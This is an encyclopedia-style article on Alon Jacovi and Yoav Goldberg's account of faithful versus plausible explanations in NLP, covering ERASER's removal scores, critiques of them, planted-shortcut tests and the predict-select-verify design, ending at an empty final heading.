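# Alon Jacovi's account of faithful explanations: its influence and its critics

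## What Jacovi and Goldberg proposed in 2020

In research on explainable artificial intelligence, faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which a model reached its output. An explanation is any account of why the model gave that output, such as a sentence or a set of rules. For models that read text, it is often a highlight, which marks the input words given as the reason for the decision, or a heat map, which gives every word an importance score. People want explanations because a neural network does too much arithmetic for anyone to follow by eye. For the same reason, they can rarely tell whether an explanation is true.

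In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg argued that researchers were confusing how accurate explanations are with how convincing they are, and that each needs its own test. Alon Jacovi did his doctoral work at Bar-Ilan University in Israel with Yoav Goldberg, a professor of computer science there. He later moved to Google, and the conference-video site Underline lists him as a research scientist there. The 2020 paper is an eight-page opinion piece that includes a literature survey but no original experiments.

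### Faithfulness and plausibility

One way to get an explanation is to explain a model after it has been built. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, did this by fitting a simple model, such as a linear one, to imitate a complicated model near a single input. The other way is to build a model that people can understand from the start. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued for building such interpretable models wherever the stakes are high, because their explanations are faithful to what they compute.

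Jacovi and Goldberg wanted both kinds held to the same standard, so they separated two qualities. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". An explanation can have either quality without the other. Suppose a developer attaches a text generator to a classifier and trains the generator on explanations that people wrote. Its sentences will sound like human explanations, but nothing in the training makes them reflect what the classifier did.

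The paper's example of the danger is recidivism prediction. A judge sees a model's forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model produced the forecast. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the forecast. Jacovi and Goldberg think this may be the worst case, since an unconvincing explanation would at least put the judge on guard.

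Jacovi and Goldberg trace the term "faithful interpretability" to Harrington and colleagues in 1985 and credit Ribeiro and colleagues with reinforcing it. The 1985 source is odd because *Harvey Friedman's Research on the Foundations of Mathematics* is a book on mathematical logic, where interpretability is a relation between formal theories. At most, the phrase comes from there. For the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, they cite two works on machine learning. In *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, Herman (2017) distinguished "descriptive" explanations, which match the model as closely as their form allows, from "persuasive" ones, which give up some accuracy to suit the user. Herman also warned that users trust models that match their expectations, so human ratings can reward agreement with a user's mistaken picture. The 2020 paper's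 reference list marks Herman's paper as withdrawn. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) used the words "plausible" and "faithful" to clarify a dispute then under way in the field.

### The assumptions behind existing tests

That dispute was over attention. An attention mechanism gives each word a weight, and the model uses those weights to combine its internal representations of the words. The weights look like a heat map of which words mattered, and many papers presented them as one. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether this was justified. For one negative movie review, a model put heavy weight on the word "waste" and gave an output of 0.01, close to the negative end of the scale. Keeping the rest of the model fixed, Jain and Wallace searched for very different weights that would leave the output unchanged. They found a set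 that emphasized "was" instead, and the output was again 0.01. They argued that the two words cannot both be responsible, so highlighting either one is misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that this search had cut the weights loose from the part of the model that computes them, and had started afresh for every review. With that much freedom, success is no surprise: an average review in the dataset has 179 words or word pieces, whose weights all feed into a single number. They trained a complete second model instead, to minimise

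TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷ stands for the predictions and α for the attention weights of the new model *a* and the original *b*. The TVD term is small when the two models predict alike, the KL term is large when their attention differs, and λ sets the trade-off between them. On movie reviews the new model's predictions stayed within 0.014 of the original's on average, while its attention differed by 0.405 on a scale that tops out near 0.693. So such impostors exist, though they are less extreme than the ones Jain and Wallace had found. They were also worse guides. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the weights to a simpler model that looks at words one at a time, the original weights produced an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, with 1 as perfect) of 0.905 and the impostor's 0.700.

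Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that the two sides were relying on different ideas of faithfulness. There was no standard definition, and each paper used its own tests. They found three assumptions underlying all of these tests. They presented the assumptions as a description of what other researchers were taking for granted, not as a definition of faithfulness, and left it to later work to determine whether the assumptions are sound.

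The model assumption, on which Wiegreffe and Pinter's impostor depends, is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same decisions, and that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to different decisions from the model's own. Researchers use the second consequence when the explanation is itself a small model, such as a decision tree. They count how often it agrees with the original model and call the result fidelity. If the explanation cannot make predictions itself, they can use forward simulation, in which a person sees the input and the explanation and guesses the model's output.

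Two sorting algorithms are a counterexample to this assumption. Bubble sort repeatedly swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order, while merge sort splits the list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Both return the same result on any list of numbers, but by different steps. A method that correctly reported the steps would give different explanations for programs with identical outputs, so it would be unfaithful under the model assumption. A method that described merge sort both times would pass, even though its explanation of bubble sort would be wrong. Fidelity has the same problem, since merge sort agrees with bubble sort on every input and would score 100% as an explanation of it.

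Rudin gave a less artificial example. Most recidivism models use age and criminal history but not race, which correlates with both. Somebody who builds a second model to explain the first could therefore end up with a rule based on race that predicts nearly the same arrests. The second model would imitate the first accurately but give a false explanation of how it works. A test could reveal the difference, because changing the recorded race while holding age and history fixed would change only the second model's output. No such test could distinguish the sorting programs, which give the same output for every input.

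One can defend the model assumption by taking "reasoning" to mean only how outputs depend on inputs. Some recent work leans this way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, define faithfulness by how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. On that reading, the two sorting programs count as the same, and a faithful explanation may not tell a user what steps the program took. The 2020 definition seems to require more, because it refers to the model's "reasoning process".

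The prediction assumption is that, on similar inputs, a single model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is then unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg place Jain and Wallace's experiment under this assumption, with its two heat maps for one review and one output. They also cite a test by Kindermans and colleagues (2019), who added a constant shift to the inputs and checked whether the explanation changed while the decision stayed the same. Such tests are hard to apply to text because one cannot change a word by a small amount. They can also refute a method with a single bad case, but cannot prove it faithful with any practical number of good ones.

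This assumption can also fail. Suppose a lender's program refuses anyone earning under 30,000 a year, and anyone earning more who has missed a payment. Two applicants who have both missed payments, one earning 29,900 and the other 30,100, are refused for different reasons. A truthful explanation would change abruptly between them, and that change would count against it under the test.

Heat maps rely on the linearity assumption, which holds that some parts of the input matter more to the model than others and that each part contributes independently of the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg draw the cautious corollary that heat maps can be faithful "under certain circumstances". Researchers usually test heat maps by erasure. They delete the words with the highest scores and expect the decision to change, or delete those with the lowest scores and expect it to stay the same. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency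 are numerical measures based on this idea. Independence is a strong assumption for language, since what "good" contributes in "not good" depends on the word before it. In a footnote, Jacovi and Goldberg say that criticism of the linearity assumption is justified and that they do not necessarily endorse it.

### Guidelines for evaluation

Jacovi and Goldberg propose five guidelines. The plainest is that researchers should state whether they are evaluating plausibility or faithfulness, and choose a method suited to that goal.

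The guideline with the widest reach is that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they already understood how the model decided, they would not need the explanation. When asked to judge, they rate how reasonable the explanation looks, which is its plausibility. Comparing explanations with human gold labels fails in the same way. These labels are reference answers from people, such as the words an annotator marked as evidence for a review's verdict, and they record what a model *should* rely on. An explanation has to work for the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. If a model reaches its verdict through a stray word that no annotator would mark, a faithful explanation would show that word and score badly against the labels.

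The guideline still allows tests that involve people. Jacovi and Goldberg list forward simulation among the existing tests. In it, people predict the model's output, and their predictions are checked against what the model did, so nobody has to judge whether the explanation is good.

In another guideline, Jacovi and Goldberg respond to Rudin. They argue that calling a model "inherently interpretable" makes a claim that should be tested in the same way as post-hoc explanations. Attention was considered inherently interpretable until the 2019 papers cast doubt on it.

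The last guideline is that better performance by users is no evidence of faithfulness. Many studies give people a model's answers with explanations and measure whether they do their task better. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that produces heat maps over text, marking random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. If the model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, a user who always follows it also gets 80, but a user who reverses its answer whenever punctuation is marked gets all 100. The maps help the user even though they are unfaithful, because the marked words and punctuation had nothing to do with the model's decisions.

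A real system could hardly know so reliably when its model is wrong, but any correlation between how good the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users somewhat. Jacovi and Goldberg did not extend the example to forward simulation, where people predict the model's output, but these maps would also pass that test, which is stricter than asking for opinions. An observer who knows the right answers would predict the output very well, since highlighted content words mean that the model answered correctly and highlighted punctuation means that it did not.

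### The "unicorn" and graded faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg observed that by 2020 researchers mostly used these tests to show that a method was not faithful, by finding a case that violated one of the assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because the result was never in doubt, and they called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". An explanation approximates the model's reasoning, so it loses information. There are more ways for a model to reach a decision than there are short explanations, so some different processes must share one, and on some inputs the explanation and the reasoning will diverge. Rudin had similarly argued that an explanation that matched the black box completely would be the model itself, and nobody would need the black box.

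The argument works well against anyone who demands perfection on every input. It does less to show that every explanation is false somewhere, because an explanation can be incomplete without being false.

Jacovi and Goldberg asked for a way to say that a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful, and they suggested two ways to do this. One is to grade a method separately for each model and task, since it might be unfaithful for question answering but good enough for the sentiment of movie reviews. Jain and Wallace had already reported a difference between models that a single verdict on attention would hide. On movie reviews, the correlation between attention and a standard measure of word importance was about 0.37 for a recurrent network, which reads words in sequence, and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processes each word separately.

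The other route is to grade faithfulness by region of the input space, down to a single input. A user could then rely on an explanation where there is good evidence for it, even if the method fails elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues took a similar approach with their imitation models. They choose a model *g* that is simple enough to read and keeps the mismatch L(f, g, πₓ) with the original model *f* small. Here πₓ measures how close other inputs lie to the input *x*, so *g* only has to match *f* near *x*.

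Jacovi and Goldberg gave no formula for either route. They left the formal measure to the research community as "a central challenge", which remains open. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) calls their framework compelling but its operational details under-specified. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses their definition, describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Several graded scores now exist, but Shanklin and colleagues prove that three of the common ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They trace such conflicts to choices that the general definition leaves open: what the explanation claims about the model, which changes to the input bear on that claim, and how to combine the results. Jacovi and Goldberg soon called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" and tried to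 complete it with what people take an explanation to mean. Shanklin and colleagues would instead make the choices separately for each use. They work through the example of the notices that American lenders must send to people whose loan applications they refuse, though some of the choices stay open even in that case.

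## Scores that remove or keep the highlighted words

### The ERASER benchmark

Two of the graded scores in use today, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, slightly predate Jacovi and Goldberg's call for such scores. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues proposed them in *ERASER* in November 2019, adapting earlier work by Yu and colleagues. The scores are part of a benchmark, a shared set of data and measures on which researchers can compare models. Jacovi and Goldberg cited the two scores in their paper a few months later as a "formal generalization of erasure". A later version of the ERASER paper cites Jacovi and Goldberg for the view that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

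ERASER brings together seven datasets of English text. In one, the task is to judge whether a movie review is positive. In another, it is to work out from a medical article whether a treatment raised or lowered some outcome. The average text has 16 words or word pieces in the shortest dataset and 4,761 in the longest. In all seven, people have marked passages that support the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues measure how well a model's highlights match these passages, but they report the result separately from faithfulness, for which they use two differences:

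comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x \ r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

Here *x* is the whole text, *r* is the highlight, *x \ r* is the text without the highlight, and *m* is the model's confidence in the answer it chose for the whole text. If the highlighted words mattered, removing them should lower that confidence a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Low sufficiency is also good, because keeping only the highlighted words should reduce confidence very little if they were enough for the decision.

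*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a two-sentence review that a model rates as positive with a confidence of 0.7. Without the highlighted words, the confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. If the highlighted words alone gave a confidence of 0.6, sufficiency would be 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. Either score is negative if the model becomes more confident after losing part of the text.

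A heat map has no natural boundary between highlighted words and the rest. DeYoung and colleagues therefore cut it off at the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words, compute the score at each point and average the results. They tried this on several sources of importance scores. One was LIME, the method of Ribeiro and colleagues that fits a simple model near a single input. Another was gradients, which measure how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in the numbers that represent a word. On movie reviews they found:

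| Importance scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention agrees best with people, while LIME does best on both faithfulness scores even though its agreement with people is barely above chance. Jacovi and Goldberg described this split between plausibility and faithfulness, but it does not appear on every dataset. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME comes first on all three measures, and attention has worse sufficiency than random scores.

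ERASER does not follow all of the 2020 guidelines. It includes select-predict models, in which one part picks words and a second part decides from those words alone. DeYoung and colleagues consider these models "inherently faithful" because it is known which words the second part received, so they report only how well the selected words agree with those people marked. Jacovi and Goldberg had asked researchers to test such claims, and Jacovi later showed how these models can mislead. ERASER also has a simpler way to turn a heat map into a highlight, by keeping as many words as people marked on average in that dataset. Human annotators then decide how much text a model ought to need, though not which words. The averages in the table avoid this problem.

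### Raising the scores without better explanations

Both scores depend on the model's confidence in texts it would not normally be given, and Hsia and colleagues exploited this. They trained a detector to distinguish whole texts, highlights alone and texts with the highlight missing, and put it in front of an ordinary classifier. If the detector identifies a whole text, the combined system returns the classifier's usual output. If it identifies a highlight alone, the system reports a confidence of 1 in the matching answer, and if it identifies a text with the highlight missing, the system reports 0. In the two-sentence review, this would raise comprehensiveness from 0.3 to 0.7, the maximum, because the score cannot exceed the confidence in the whole text.

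The table shows results on movie reviews, with the top 10% of words as the highlight. Hsia and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign, so the figures here are converted to ERASER's version, in which lower is better. The integrated gradients method averages gradients between a blank input and the real one.

| Highlights from | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sufficiency, original | Sufficiency, wrapped |
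|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Random choice | 0.01 | 0.65 | 0.06 | −0.12 |

The wrapper didn't change the predictions on ordinary reviews or the highlights. But random highlights scored 0.65 on comprehensiveness with the wrapper, while LIME scored 0.38 without it. Sufficiency changed less because it had little room to improve: the original classifier was already 85.8% confident on average when given only the highlight. Comprehensiveness had more room to rise because the classifier was still 77.7% confident when the highlight was removed.

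On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, comprehensiveness rose by 0.63 on average. The paper reports the same figures for random highlights on both datasets, which looks like a copying error, since the classifiers and detectors differ. That row does not affect the results for the other methods.

Even if the wrapped model counts as a new model, its confidence collapses without the highlighted words only because of a rule that has no effect when it reads a normal review. The scores can't be used to distinguish that rule from a real dependence on the highlight. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the scores are unsuitable as benchmarks, because people can raise them without making any explanation more faithful. They also defeated EVAL-X, which uses a separate model to catch highlights that merely encode the answer, by choosing words based only on the predicted answer.

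This is a strong case against using the scores as targets, but a weaker one against using them to study a model that nobody built to game them. For the unwrapped classifier, LIME scored 0.38 and random words scored 0.01, so LIME still found words whose removal affects the model. It is unclear why removing them has this effect, because an ordinary model may also behave differently on incomplete texts without being designed to.

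### Texts unlike the training data

A model trained on complete reviews has never learned how to handle a review with half its words missing. The usual objection is that when the model's confidence falls, the cause could be the lost evidence or the strangeness of the text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this was too loosely put. They pointed out that for one particular trained model, removing the words certainly caused the fall. The problem is that the size of the fall partly reflects things other than what the model learned.

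Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To test an explanation, a researcher replaces the word with a blank marker and records the change in the model's confidence. The marker never occurred in the training data for this task, so the model's response to it depends largely on its random starting weights and the settings its designers chose. Readers of an importance score expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues call a score that doesn't meet this expectation "socially misaligned", a term from a later paper by Jacovi and Goldberg.

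Their remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts as well as full ones. They pair every training text with a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words, chosen at random. Across six datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the models much less sensitive to missing words. It is a good option for someone about to train a model, but it doesn't help with a model already in use, because retraining would produce a different model from the one the explanation was supposed to be about.

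There is also the question of how to remove a word. A researcher can delete it, blank it out or put another word in its place. Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, showed that this choice can decide which explanation method wins. They compared three methods on a sentiment classifier:

- Leave-one-out deletes each word in turn and records the change in the output.
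- Marg replaces each word with likely alternatives.
- HEDGE blanks out the words around a phrase to see what the phrase does alone.

When the test deleted the top-ranked words, leave-one-out came first with 0.541, against 0.477 for Marg. When the test replaced them with likely alternatives, Marg came first, by 0.391 to 0.378. HEDGE was last both times, so Ju and colleagues designed a test that blanked out the *unimportant* words, and HEDGE came first with 0.978. Marg's lead in the second test is small and the third test was designed to produce its result, but the pattern fits their explanation. A removal score is itself an explanation method, and one that removes a word at a time is the same as leave-one-out. Comparing a heat map with a removal score shows how similar the two methods are, which is evidence of the heat map's faithfulness only if the removal method is itself faithful.

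The same doubt applies to LIME's good results on ERASER. LIME computes importance scores by hiding random words and observing how the output changes, so it resembles the test used to evaluate it. If only high scores mattered, researchers could skip explanation methods and search for the highest-scoring highlight. Hase and colleagues wrote such a search, which beat the next-best method by up to 17 points out of 100 on comprehensiveness.

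### Planting a known cause

None of these tests has an independent record of what the model used. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), who thank Jacovi for suggestions, got one in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by planting the cause themselves. They copied real texts, inserted invented words at random positions and relabelled the copies according to those words. In the simplest version, one invented word always means "negative" and another "positive". In a harder version, both words appear and their order decides the label. In a third, an invented word counts only if another special word is present. The altered copies added 20% to each dataset.

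Bastings and colleagues then checked that the model had learned the rule. On new texts whose labels followed the invented words, models trained with the planted copies were right at least 99.7% of the time. Models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Nothing else in those texts could predict the label, so a faithful heat map should rank the invented words highest. The main score is the share of top-ranked words that were planted, with 1 as perfect.

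They tested two kinds of model on three datasets, with all three versions of the rule. For BERT, a language model from Google, ranking words by the size of their gradient scored 0.99 or more in seven of the nine cases. For an LSTM, a recurrent network, the same method scored only about 0.5 in six of the nine. Multiplying the gradient by the word's representation found every single-word shortcut in the LSTM but scored between 0.29 and 0.59 for BERT. Its score for the LSTM dropped to 0.35 on long movie reviews when the shortcut needed a second word. These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's suggestion to grade a method separately for each model and task.

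They also differ from the ERASER ranking. When the order of two planted words decided the label of a movie review, gradient size scored 0.96 for BERT, while LIME scored 0.71 even with 3,000 altered copies of each review. In ERASER, LIME beat gradients on movie reviews. This difference is a reason not to choose a method on removal scores alone. The results don't directly contradict each other, though, because the two studies used different models and may have turned gradients into scores differently.

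Planted shortcuts meet the 2020 guideline against human gold labels, because the reference answer comes from a cause the researchers control. But that cause is very simple, and a model that follows one invented word has a much easier task than one that weighs the praise and complaints in a mixed review. Finding the planted word is therefore only a basic check, though a method that fails it has a serious problem.

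### Continued use and repairs

In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found that papers usually rely on a single test of faithfulness. The results are "often mutually incompatible", so readers cannot compare findings across papers. Lyu and colleagues recommend using several tests, including planted causes and predicting the model's output from the explanation. They do not include removal scores among these tests, partly because removing words produces unnatural texts and partly because the scores depend on the linearity assumption. For example, if a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful", removing either one may not change the model's output, even though the model used both.

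Researchers still use the scores. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, calls them "widely adopted". *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) uses them to evaluate a new training method, and the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports them for highlights from language models. But the formulas now differ. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* divides the fall in confidence by the original confidence, and the thesis subtracts logarithms. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 therefore gives a comprehensiveness of 0.30 in ERASER, 0.43 in *Hybrid Attribution Priors* and 0.56 in the thesis.

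Even when two models are scored with the same formula, comparing their scores can mislead. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) show this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The first model's weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second's are 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. With every input set to 1, both models output 1, and the weights themselves are a perfectly faithful explanation. Removing the first model's inputs one by one, starting with the most important, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and finally 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model the average is 0.90. The second model scores higher because it relies on fewer inputs, although its explanation is no more faithful.

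Real models differ in the same way. On short restaurant and shop reviews, the highest score any ranking of words could reach was about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies in leading venues that had compared such scores across models. They propose searching for the lowest and highest possible scores for each text and rescaling the actual score relative to them. This often changed which model looked more faithful, but it rarely changed the order of explanation methods within one model. ERASER compares attention and LIME within one model, so its comparison should hold despite this objection.

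A softer form of removal keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that methods that assign higher scores then keep more of the text. On movie reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, while three gradient-based methods kept about 20, and random scores did better on sufficiency. Huang and Chan rescale the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. After rescaling, random scores ranked last on sufficiency, averaged over five datasets, but on comprehensiveness they still beat three of the eight real methods for one language model and two for the other. Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still be unlike natural text.

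These scores have another problem when a language model writes whole passages. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) tests explanations that pick out the source sentences behind a generated sentence. It removes those source sentences, has the model write again and checks whether the new text still supports the original generated sentence. Often it does, because the model can produce plausible text from what it learned in training. A source sentence may therefore score as unimportant even though it shaped the original output.

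## How Jacovi revised the definition

### Faithful highlights that mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg soon decided that faithfulness was not enough. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (June 2020), they called the requirement "vague and incomplete" and based this complaint on select-predict models, which had looked like the safest case. These models have two parts. The selector reads the whole text *x* and produces a highlight *h*, a list with a 1 for each word to keep and a 0 for each word to hide. The predictor, m_p, then gives the output m(x) = m_p(h ⊙ x), where ⊙ means hiding the words marked 0.

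Researchers had accepted these highlights as faithful because the predictor receives no other input. But the selector receives the full input, and if its training involves the final task, it could compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of highlights.

The selector could pass its answer to the predictor in code, by marking words near the start of a text for one answer and near the end for another. The predictor could then use the position and ignore the words. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation, because the highlight carries information in a way its readers would not expect. To test whether this could happen in practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict the decisions of each of three published select-predict models from the positions of the marked words alone. On AG News, a set of news articles in four categories, it was right 35–42% of the time,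 compared with 25% by chance. They say nothing guarantees that the predictors ignored this signal, though the result does not prove they used it.

Comparing the results with chance overstates what the selection adds, though. In a second experiment, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted the decisions from counts of commas, dashes, capital letters and similar features. Counts from the complete AG News articles gave 41% accuracy, so articles in different categories must differ in these features before a selector is applied. Counts from the highlighted words gave 43–48%. The modest gain of roughly 2 to 6 points is a better estimate of the selection's contribution.

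A selector can also mislead without any code. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." In their example, "Iran" predicts negative reviews in the training data more reliably than "disappointed" does, since people also write "not disappointed". The selector has also been trained to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving a country's name as a reason. It therefore classifies the review as negative because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor also answers "negative", because it receives "disappointed" only when the selector has already classified a review as negative. Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would reverse the decision, yet the highlight makes the error look like an innocent misreading of "disappointed". Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector.

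Their third complaint is that select-predict models are often less accurate, whereas people can explain a decision without getting worse at making it. On AG News, the three models made 33%, 50% and 199% more errors than models of the same design that read the full text. On IMDB film reviews, the increase was 13% to 22%. These percentages are relative, so going from 10 errors in 100 to 15 counts as a 50% increase. Accuracy did not fall in two of the combinations of model and dataset. The designs vary between experiments, so the figures cannot be used to rank the models.

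### Aligned faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg drew on psychology to diagnose the problem. When people explain behaviour, they describe what led to what (causal attribution) and ascribe intentions (social attribution). In "she drank the water because she was thirsty", the thirst supplies the purpose. In a 1944 experiment by Heider and Simmel, people ascribed emotions and intentions even to simple moving shapes. Readers of a highlight likewise assume that the words were picked out for some purpose. Describing a select-predict model as "first select, then predict" can be causally accurate even when readers infer the wrong purpose from it.

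Jacovi and Goldberg split the standard for faithfulness in two. An explanation method is faithful if it gives accurate causal information about how the model decided. It has aligned faithfulness if the model also behaves as people reading the explanation would assume.

They think readers are likely to assume that a highlight serves one of two purposes. It may be a summary, chosen before any decision so that someone can decide from it, or evidence, chosen afterwards to support a decision already made. Select-predict models guarantee neither. The highlight is not evidence for the decision, because selection officially comes first. It may not be a summary either, because the selector may already have made a hidden prediction, a process they call "predict-select-predict". A true summary would need a selector with no access to the final task, and they knew of no model that had one.

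The new definition explains why the highlight in the "Iran" review is wrong even though the predictor saw only "disappointed". It is harder to apply than the old one because what people assume depends on the reader and the task. Jacovi and Goldberg offer no score for alignment. They based their list of likely assumptions on argument and did not ask readers.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue against demanding more plausible highlights, even though a highlight that encodes its answer in commas looks absurd. "Disappointed" deceives readers because it is a more plausible reason than "Iran". Someone who asks for an explanation wants to understand the decision, and may not want to be persuaded that it was right. When the model is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes the error deceptive, so they call pursuing plausibility "an ethical issue".

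Jin and colleagues (2023) extend this argument in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (XAI is short for explainable AI). Plausibility was a popular criterion. A review of papers from 2014 to 2020 found 181 that proposed an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively, and 68 of them measured plausibility. Jin and colleagues assume that the explanations are already reasonably faithful and argue that plausibility is a bad target even then. If a method makes all its explanations more convincing, it also makes the explanations of wrong answers more convincing. They prove that if plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, a person working with the AI can never be more accurate than the better of the two working alone. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time and a doctor 70%. If the doctor accepts half of the AI's answers at random and otherwise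 uses her own judgement, the pair will be right 75% of the time, so she would do better to accept every answer.

They still give plausibility a smaller role. If an explanation tends to look sensible when the AI is right and odd when it is wrong, users can spot mistakes. Researchers could then measure how closely plausibility tracks correctness. In earlier work on grading brain tumours from scans, the same group found correlations of only about 0.3 to 0.4 across 16 explanation methods. This role for plausibility is compatible with Jacovi and Goldberg's view, in which users judge for themselves whether the model's reasons make sense. Both papers oppose training or choosing explanations so that users will judge them sensible.

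Aligned faithfulness has had some uptake. Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, divide an explanation into evidence taken from the model, such as attention weights, and an interpretation, such as the claim that a large weight marks an important word. They argue that aligned faithfulness applies only to the interpretation, because a set of weights has no meaning until somebody gives it one. They also suggest an overall score:

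Φ = Σ εᵢ φᵢ

For each step *i* of the model's processing, ε is how much of the step the evidence covers and φ is how accurately the interpretation describes it. Separating the two is useful because it shows that the mistake in the attention debate was in what people claimed about the weights. The formula is less useful because it requires a measure of φ, which was already the unsolved problem. For attention, the proposed ε is the share of the model's parameters in the attention layer, which is a crude guide to how much the layer matters.

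### Predict-select-verify

Jacovi and Goldberg proposed to fix highlights by changing the order of events:

1. The predictor reads the whole text and decides.
2. The selector picks out words to support that decision.
3. The predictor reads only those words, and the highlight stands if the decision is the same.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this predict-select-verify. The highlight is now evidence for a decision already made, as readers may assume it to be. The selector cannot influence the decision, because the decision comes first, and the model keeps the accuracy of one that reads the whole text. Accuracy may still drop a little, because the predictor must also process fragments. Jacovi and Goldberg trained theirs partly on randomly highlighted texts, and when Hase and colleagues later trained models on incomplete texts, accuracy fell slightly.

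Many highlights will pass the check, including useless ones such as the single word "nice" in a long product review. To find more informative ones, Jacovi and Goldberg use the idea that people rarely ask just "why P?" and usually mean "why P rather than Q?". The user sees the model's decision *c*, names an alternative *ĉ* and marks the words *h* that seem to support it. If the model does not choose *ĉ* from those words alone, the user learns that it disagrees about what they show. If it does choose *ĉ*, a search finds the smallest set of extra words that brings the model back to its original decision:

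h_c = the shortest highlight that contains *h*, adds at least one word and gives m_p(h_c ⊙ x) = c

The extra words changed the model's choice from *ĉ* to *c*. An automatic version starts with the longest highlight from which the model chooses the alternative.

One example is an AG News story headlined "Siemens Says Cellphone Flaw May Hurt Users and Its Profit", which belongs under Business but which the model classified as Sci/Tech. Given the body of the story without the headline, the model chose Business. Adding back any one of "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" changed its choice back to Sci/Tech. A developer who concluded from this that the model associates the company's name with technology could be wrong, because the body also mentions Siemens and the model still chose Business from it. The model may have been so close to choosing Sci/Tech from the body alone that adding almost any word would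 have changed its choice.

The check therefore guarantees only that a highlight is enough for the same decision, not that it caused the decision. For example, an ordinary model might read a whole film review and decide on "negative" because of "Iran". If it would also choose "negative" from "disappointed" alone, then "disappointed" passes the check, and the reader is as misled as before. Jacovi and Goldberg say that dominant selectors are impossible under predict-select-verify. This is true in the sense that the selector no longer controls the decision, but the harm they were worried about can still occur. They do acknowledge that many highlights can satisfy the condition and that a highlight need not include everything the predictor considered. A reader who treats a highlight only as supporting evidence will not be misled, but the paper includes only worked examples and no study of whether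 readers do this.

### What people understand from an explanation

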